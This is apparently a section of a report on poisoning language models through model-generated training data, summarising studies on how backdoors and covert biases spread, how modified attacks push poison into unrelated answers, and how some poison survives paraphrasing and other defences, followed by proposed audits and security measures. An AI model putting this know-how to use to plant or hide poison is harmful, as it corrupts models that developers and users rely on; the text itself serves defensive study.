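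### Text generated by other models

Poisoned content could also spread from one model to another trained on its answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested this by poisoning a model, asking it ordinary questions and measuring how many answers contained the poisoned content. With existing attacks, fewer than 0.1% did, even when the attacks worked well on the poisoned model itself.

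Most poison affects only a narrow subject or a particular trigger, and ordinary questions rarely include either. For example, an attacker might make a model praise Donald Trump whenever someone asks about him. The team searched more than four million questions from public training datasets for the subjects of such attacks. Between 0.00% and 0.24% of the questions matched, depending on the dataset and subject. Poisoning the first model more heavily doesn't change this, because the attacker doesn't control which questions the second developer asks.

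Liang and colleagues conclude that training on generated data strongly resists existing attacks. But less than 0.1% of a large dataset may still be many examples. In one dataset of 939,343 questions, about 850 (0.09%) concerned one attacked subject. If the poisoned model gave a poisoned answer to each, the second model would train on more than three times as many poisoned examples as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining, though the attacks are different and the numbers aren't directly comparable. A backdoor with an unusual trigger should be much less likely to spread, because hardly any ordinary questions would contain the trigger.

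The team then modified the attacks so that the poison also appeared in answers to unrelated questions. This put far more poison into the generated data. The modified attacks were only slightly less successful on the original poisoned model than the unmodified ones, and they worked about as well on models trained on the generated data.

Poison that spreads this way has to appear in ordinary answers, so the second developer has a chance to find it. The developer could check whether the same unexpected content appears in answers to unrelated questions, or ask a model from another source the same questions and compare the answers. The comparison would help only if the other model hadn't learned from the same poisoned data.

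Such a comparison may be unable to detect some poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert poison in generated training data survived eleven data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. In the main experiments, however, the whole dataset was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean examples, the attack's strength depended on the share of poison, unlike in the 250-document study. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as with 4,000 among 10,000.

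The difference may arise because this attack gave the model a general bias toward a chosen subject. Clean examples of the same kind may counteract that bias, but they hardly affect a response to a rare trigger. If so, a developer could weaken this kind of poison by limiting how much of the training data comes from any one model.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data checks and provenance records with audits of the trained model. An audit may involve questioning the model at length or examining its internal workings for signs of tampering. In their experiments, audits sometimes detected attacks, but did worse when the hidden liking appeared only with a trigger.

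Banerjee and Aarne also call for both kinds of check, along with tighter security around the training systems and monitoring of models in use. They consider all of these significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market pressure alone will get the necessary work funded. Among other measures, they propose that the US government organise exercises in which private security firms try to poison leading models.
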